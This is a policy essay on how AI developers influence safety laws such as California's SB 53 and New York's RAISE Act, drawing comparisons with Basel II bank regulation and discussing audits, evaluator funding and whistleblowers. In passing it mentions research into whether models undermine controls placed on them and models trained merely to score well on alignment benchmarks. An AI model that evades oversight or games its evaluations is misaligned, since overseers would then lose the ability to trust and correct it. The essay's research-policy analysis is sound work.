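*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 methods of influence and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The total is weak evidence of how strong the influence is, which the researchers did not try to measure. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they took from a collection about regulation and capture, but in only 3% of the 75 they took from Reuters. Two people read each article, and for 35 articles they did not agree on any method until they had discussed it. The list also counts breaking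 existing law as capture, although a company that ignores copyright does not shape any new rule by doing so.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies dominate the evidence that regulators receive. The researchers used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that companies can control what regulators know through public comments alone. But a company's main advantage probably comes from unpublished test results and private conversations, which a count of citations would miss.

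### Access and expertise

AI companies had plenty of early access to policymakers. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

Large banks were almost the only interest group involved in the early stage of Basel II. People who wanted stricter rules, by contrast, took part in California's AI bill SB 53 from the start, because three advocacy groups sponsored it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

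AI developers' knowledge advantage over regulators is at least as large as the banks' was, because regulators have no equivalent of loan defaults to check developers' estimates against. Companies also decide how much outsiders learn. One expert told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers were still publishing such details. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

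*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognise their own ignorance seek help from those with expertise, who in AI are mostly the dominant companies. The Basel Committee similarly depended on banks' data.

### People who change sides

A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a clause in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it. Birhane and colleagues found ten such cases in the 100 articles they analyzed, six of them American.

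The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much this mattered. Some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because companies would value the officials who wrote them. None suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as an earlier scholar had said they do with the financial industry. The evidence for banking is also stronger, because the study of regulators' speeches linked long careers at large banks to what officials said about regulation, while the AI research offers only individual cases.

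### Company practice becomes law

Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety testing and plans that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most of the companies covered already published safety policies, though inconsistently. Similarly, in the 1990s the Basel Committee accepted the VaR models that large banks were already using.

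Such a law can suit the companies. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their current practices made compulsory, because they would not have to spend more but their competitors would have to catch up.

Banks had built VaR models to manage their own trading, whereas developers write safety frameworks partly for outsiders to read. Some of the experts worried that Anthropic's first safety policy and companies' 2023 promises to the White House were setting the agenda for regulation. If so, a company can influence a law by publishing a voluntary policy well before anyone drafts a bill.

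Rules based on company practice can also spread. Weber describes how the Basel approach to internal models led to an American programme for securities firms and a European plan for insurers. New York adopted California's wording within months.

### How California's audit requirement disappeared

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended independent assessments of developers. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added a version of this to SB 53 that would require large developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their own safety plans. The requirement would start only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

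The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret. It came out weaker on 29 August, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Within days, Transformer reported that the audits had been removed. Legislators made further cuts on 5 September.

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and the first change it listed was the removal of the audits. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would have to send the state only confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, rather than publish the assessments.

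It is not publicly known who asked for the audits to be removed. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. His staff said they could not answer questions about individual edits. Legislative officials later declined to release records of contacts with industry, the Public Press reported.

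TechNet plausibly demanded that the audit requirement be cut from SB 53, because it objected to a similar clause in Illinois in 2026. Its representative said the Illinois clause would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. But technology trade groups had opposed SB 53 even before the committee added audits, so their opposition to the bill does not show that they demanded the cut.

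The change meets the first two parts of Commain's test for influence, since the rule moved in the direction the lobby wanted. An official document gives the opponents' concerns as the reason for the change, which is better evidence that lobbying caused it than exists for most of Basel II. It is harder to say how much the public lost, because no audit would have been due before 2030.

Illinois made the audits compulsory in a law signed on 6 July 2026, about ten months after California dropped them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditors will check whether each developer complies with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

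In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state approve organisations that evaluate AI. The bill does not require developers to use them, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains.

Early decisions in Basel were hard to reverse, but any American state can reopen a question that another state has settled, unless Congress stops it.

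### The governor's rewrite in New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text of the RAISE Act with language nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on California's approach. The amendments she signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

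New York's bill also contained an audit requirement, but sources disagree about when it was removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the March amendments dropped it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also says the law as signed in December included a yearly audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* instead attributes the requirement to the bill as first introduced.

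Hochul's reasons for the rewrite are less clear than her role in it. Lobbyists had argued for uniform state rules and negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The American Prospect pointed to fundraisers that technology interests had recently held for her. The week news of the rewrite broke, the super PAC Leading the Future released an ad attacking Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," a source told Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

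Other evidence complicates this explanation. Bores himself had held a fundraiser that raised about $250,000 for Hochul, and her spokeswoman said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. Hochul may have wanted uniform rules for her own reasons, or she may have yielded to pressure she expected but had not yet faced.

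Some of the edits made the laws stricter. Both states lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50. New York also gave its regulator broad power to write further rules, a power California's law lacks, according to Cooley. But these gains are small compared with the loss of the release ban and most of the penalties.

Europe's code of practice followed a similar course. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that industry participation significantly shaped the code and that it leaves developers considerable discretion. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that successive drafts weakened the code until human rights protections were optional.

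### Opponents and rivals

Large banks met little organised resistance until the main decisions on internal ratings had been made, whereas AI developers face it on almost every bill. Labour and civil society groups backed SB 53, and 73 of the 79 letters that New York legislators received on the original RAISE Act supported it. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed.

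This opposition has helped pass laws, but it did not save the strongest clauses. Letters and polls have less influence when a few people settle the final wording in private.

The developers are also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks instead. In Illinois, both companies backed a bill, but TechNet attacked its audit clause. Large banks disagreed about many details of Basel II, but had no comparable split over whether to allow internal ratings.

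Even if AI companies disagree, however, one of them may still be able to block a law. In Basel, one objecting regulator could hold up a proposal. An American governor can veto a bill alone, so the bill's opponents may need to persuade only one person. Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, and Hochul's power to veto the RAISE Act helped her rewrite it.

### What developers gain

Basel II let banks replace fixed risk weights with their own estimates, which removed part of an existing public protection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead created duties for developers that had previously made only voluntary promises. This is the most important difference between the two cases. Even a weak framework law leaves the public better informed than before, so a diluted AI law is not necessarily harmful.

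The difference shrinks when a new law removes existing duties or rights. Federal preemption could cancel state requirements, and the liability shield proposed in Illinois's SB 3444 would have limited people's ability to sue. A weak law can also discourage stronger ones. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" but would "suddenly become the ceiling".

A developer's gain is also harder to measure than a bank's, which regulators could express as a percentage of required capital. Developers mainly gain freedom and speed. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue, a 30-day delay for outside testing would postpone about $820 million of sales, far more than the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53. But no regulator can calculate in advance how long a stricter law would delay each developer.

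The incentive to understate risk also differs. A bank saves a little capital on every loan whose risk it understates. A developer gains most by judging a powerful model to be just below one of its own danger thresholds, because it then avoids stricter safeguards. Researchers could detect the banks' bias across thousands of loans, but bias at an AI company would affect only a few large decisions, which would make it harder to detect.

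### How public is the process?

State legislatures publish their bills, so anyone can compare one version with the next, whereas researchers who studied Basel II had to rely on interviews and leaks to learn what regulators had wanted. But the most important edits to SB 53 and the RAISE Act came out of private talks, much as the most important edits to Basel II did.

The public hearing on the rewritten SB 53 took place on 11 September 2025. It allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the CalMatters transcript (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day. People could see that the audits had been removed from it, but they had little time to respond.

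### Published comparisons with bank regulation

Researchers who study AI lobbying, including Birhane et al. and Tran et al., tend to compare it with lobbying by the tobacco and oil industries. Writers who draw on bank regulation mostly look for tools that AI regulators could copy.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues that AI governance today has a problem like that of bank regulation before 2008, which reforms such as Basel III have since addressed. In both cases, regulators may discover a risk without acting on it, and review firms one at a time while the same risk builds up across the industry. The proposal adapts six features of Basel III. For example, developers whose models gain capabilities faster would automatically have to adopt stronger safeguards, much as a bank with more risk-weighted assets needs more capital. One measure is the number of hours spent on red-teaming, which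 means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

The banks' record suggests a problem with this plan. If developers supplied the figures for the new measures, they would have the same kind of reason to skew them as banks had. They could also easily increase the hours they spend on testing without making the tests more rigorous.

In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Shannon Kelly, a former senior bank regulator, draws on the way banks check their models. She recommends similar testing for AI systems before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. She also proposes a non-profit self-regulatory organisation that would certify AI products. It could examine developers' confidential data and algorithms under strict non-disclosure agreements, which she thinks no individual private institution would be allowed to do.

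The ECB's review of banks' models supports Kelly's view that certifiers need this access. But regulators had already approved those models, and a certifier that depended on the industry for funding or staff could miss faults too.

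## Which safeguards would limit developers' influence?

The safeguard with the best evidence is to stop firms from choosing and paying the people who check them. Most others are plausible but poorly tested. Many of these go back to *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, looked for ways to use firms' knowledge without giving them control.

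### Enforced self-regulation and tripartism

Under enforced self-regulation, each firm writes rules for its own business, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. A compliance unit inside the firm does most of the day-to-day checking. The state inspects that unit, and it is illegal for a firm to break its approved rules. Requiring an official to sign each firm's rules makes regulatory capture easier to see.

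Under the IRB approach, which comes close to this design, national supervisors still approved many models with severe faults. The American framework laws are further from the design because they don't require any official to approve a developer's rules.

The compliance unit is a weak point too, since its staff depend on the firm for their careers. Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate, but lets them decide who carries out the assurance work.

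Ayres and Braithwaite's other proposal, tripartism, brings in a public-interest group as a third party. The group has access to all the regulator's information, joins negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue under the same law if the regulator fails to act. A firm that has won over the regulator must also win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the seat, so that a tougher group could replace one that had become too friendly.

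The group might still be captured, or be so hostile that it blocks sensible agreements. It also needs enough expertise to understand the information it sees, some of which, in AI, would be dangerous if it leaked. Experience in insurance is somewhat encouraging. A Texas state office represents consumers before the insurance regulator, and the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, who studied this and similar programmes, concluded that they can help prevent capture if governments design them well.

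California's SB 53 had part of this safeguard. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and so had a place in the drafting, but it still lost its audit requirement during private talks. Including such groups protects the public only if they can take part in the meetings where the final wording is settled. The groups also can't enforce the law, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

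### Safeguards for making the rules

Other measures aim to make it harder for developers to dominate lawmaking itself. Each has a drawback, and few exist in a strong form for AI.

| Safeguard | Cost | Main objection | Position in AI lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice to all sides | Delay | Well-connected firms will hear even earlier | Bills are public, but late changes leave little time to respond |
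| Published drafts and contacts | Record-keeping | Frank talks may move to unrecorded channels | Senior European Commission members register meetings; California withheld records on SB 53 |
| Funded opposing expertise | Public money or a levy | Someone has to choose whom to fund | No such scheme in the state framework laws |
| Limits on moving between regulator and firm | A smaller pool of recruits | Regulators need people who know the industry | General ethics rules only |
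| Votes by accountable bodies | Slower rules | Firms can lobby legislators too | Legislatures vote, but governors have rewritten or vetoed bills |
| Scheduled review | Staff time and uncertainty | Firms get another chance to weaken the rules | Yearly review of standards in the FRONTIER Act |

Notice has to explain what people stand to lose, and the first draft of Basel II did not explain this to small banks. California already requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote. SB 53 met that rule, but the 72 hours were of little use to anyone who wanted to restore the audits. A month's notice of major changes would help more, though it would also give opponents of a good bill a month to attack it.

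Publishing regulators' contacts with outside parties reveals an imbalance but doesn't correct it. After the financial crisis, US agencies published logs of their meetings about the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec found that financial firms, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the meetings. Even with the logs public, the other side still lacked the staff to attend.

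One safeguard would be to fund experts who can challenge developers. In 2010, members of the European Parliament from several parties complained that they heard far more from banks than from anyone else, and their appeal led to the creation of Finance Watch, a public-interest group with some EU funding. A group that depends on government money may hesitate to criticise the government, so a fixed levy on developers would be safer than a yearly grant. Funding alone would not have been enough in Basel, because the academics had plenty of expertise but lacked the banks' data. A funded critic of AI developers would also need access to test results.

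The evidence on job moves is mixed. Former bankers' speeches tended to follow the views of large banks on issues that divided those banks. But Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2017 that financial firms' risk tended to fall after they hired former regulators, which suggests that some firms hire them for expertise rather than favours. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their job before they can work for a bank they examined. A similar limit for AI officials would have few drawbacks, but a ban on hiring from developers would do far more harm because it would exclude so many of the people with expertise.

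Legislative votes have blocked some of what developers wanted, most clearly when the Senate rejected the freeze on state AI laws. Votes are a weaker safeguard on technical details, which legislators may not notice.

Scheduled review is useful only if its findings lead to action. In 2006 the Basel Committee left its scaling factor unchanged even though its review had shown a fall in large banks' capital requirements. If the 2004 accord had required the factor to rise automatically after any fall, the Committee would have needed reasons not to raise it. An AI law could similarly tighten its thresholds after a set number of serious incidents unless the regulator published a reason to keep them.

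### A minimum that no assessment can undercut

An AI version of banking's output floor would require certain safeguards whatever a developer's own assessment concluded.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task, and 30% of them succeed. The developer's framework calls for strict safeguards only above 50%, so it sells the model with ordinary ones. If the law required strict safeguards above 20%, the developer would have to apply them to this model despite its own more lenient threshold. A developer that had chosen 10% would still have to follow its own stricter rule.

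This protects against a lenient threshold, but the developer could still make the test easier to pass. If it recruits less capable novices or gives them less time, their success rate might fall from 30% to 15%, and the model would pass. The EU weakened its output floor in much the same way when it let banks use their own default estimates to determine which unrated companies get a lower risk weight. Someone other than the developer therefore has to run the test, or at least repeat it.

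The main objection is that nobody knows what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. She worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

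Her objection is strong against a floor built on such scores, but much weaker against one made up of basic precautions, such as protecting a model from theft or monitoring AI agents inside the company. A law could require these of every large developer, though some harmless models would then have safeguards they don't need. No American state law contains such a floor. New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models might have served as one, but the governor's rewrite removed it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

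A floor also requires a regulator with the power to reject assessments that fall below it. The regulator would need expert staff, and officials could abuse the power. The European Commission has a version of this power and the FRONTIER Act would create another, but the state framework laws don't include one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

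This kind of access addresses a weakness in earlier tests, which often examined only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also learns little about how a company monitors its own agents.

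METR had already criticised Anthropic when METR had less access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

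The next report, in August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, the private version said that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible, although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

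METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's report is what would be expected from a developer that gains by staying just under its own threshold, but also from an honest developer whose uncertain estimate fell near it. Without METR, the public could not have learned that the question was so close. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

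### Who may redact?

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions. Under the October terms, it has no veto but can still require redactions.

METR's main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers when those conclusions depended on something it had to leave out.

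Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study, holding around fifteen interviews and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. With a range that wide, other experts would want to check the reasoning, but the redactions prevent them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere, since publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the risk. One solution is to let a government body with no commercial interest in the result see the full text and rule on disputed redactions.

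OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

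NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but also thought the pilot fell short of the promise. One feature is still worth copying into law, which is that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is a very small burden for a developer, and it stops people from mistaking a narrow test for a broad one.

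### How METR differs from a bank examiner

METR has much less power over Anthropic than an American bank examiner has over a bank, but it can tell the public far more.

| | METR at Anthropic | American bank examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the company | Law |
| Who pays | Donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models | The regulator, in some cases through compulsory fees on banks |
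| Information | What the company agrees to share | What the examiner demands; obstruction is a crime |
| Publication | Conclusions, subject to redaction | Examination reports are confidential |
| After a bad finding | Public criticism | Orders, fines or the removal of managers |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees, and an accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit.

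METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is when the public would need it most. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by letting officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Kwon and Casper note that its penalties would not apply to systems a company uses only internally.

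Legal powers don't prevent capture either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the crisis. His report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Because examination reports were secret, outsiders could not tell which examiners had been too lenient with their bank. The two systems fail in different ways, so a good law would combine an examiner's right to demand information with METR's freedom to publish. It could also require evaluators to rotate between companies, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

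Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, such as letting auditors read the most sensitive material only in a closed environment.

### Who should pay the evaluators?

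METR says it accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. In September Anthropic said it would pay its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither existed yet.

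The best evidence that payment affects auditors' reports comes from pollution control in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

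The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Chimney smoke is also far easier to remeasure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. But auditors of AI developers would have at least as much room to be lenient as those in the experiment, since it would be harder to prove them wrong.

A levy could fund the same system for AI. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue would raise $50 million a year. METR, by comparison, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The regulator would assign the evaluators, and developers could object only to a real conflict of interest. The main objection is that few people are qualified, and a regulator may choose worse than a developer that knows which skills it needs. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators but still let each developer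 hire its own.

### Staff who report problems

Even an evaluator inside the company may miss what employees know. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection leaves out most other staff, who may also notice a problem. New York's RAISE Act contains no such protection, according to Kwon and Casper. Wider protection would produce some mistaken reports, and developers would object that employees might reveal trade secrets or dangerous details. The law should therefore direct reports to an official who can keep them confidential.

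Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to report violations. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41% of the cases to light in health care, where the law often lets them claim a share of the money recovered for the government, and only 14% in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of what regulators collect in large cases. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so on the same terms an employee who exposed a violation could receive at most $300,000, an amount a senior AI researcher might well earn in a few months.
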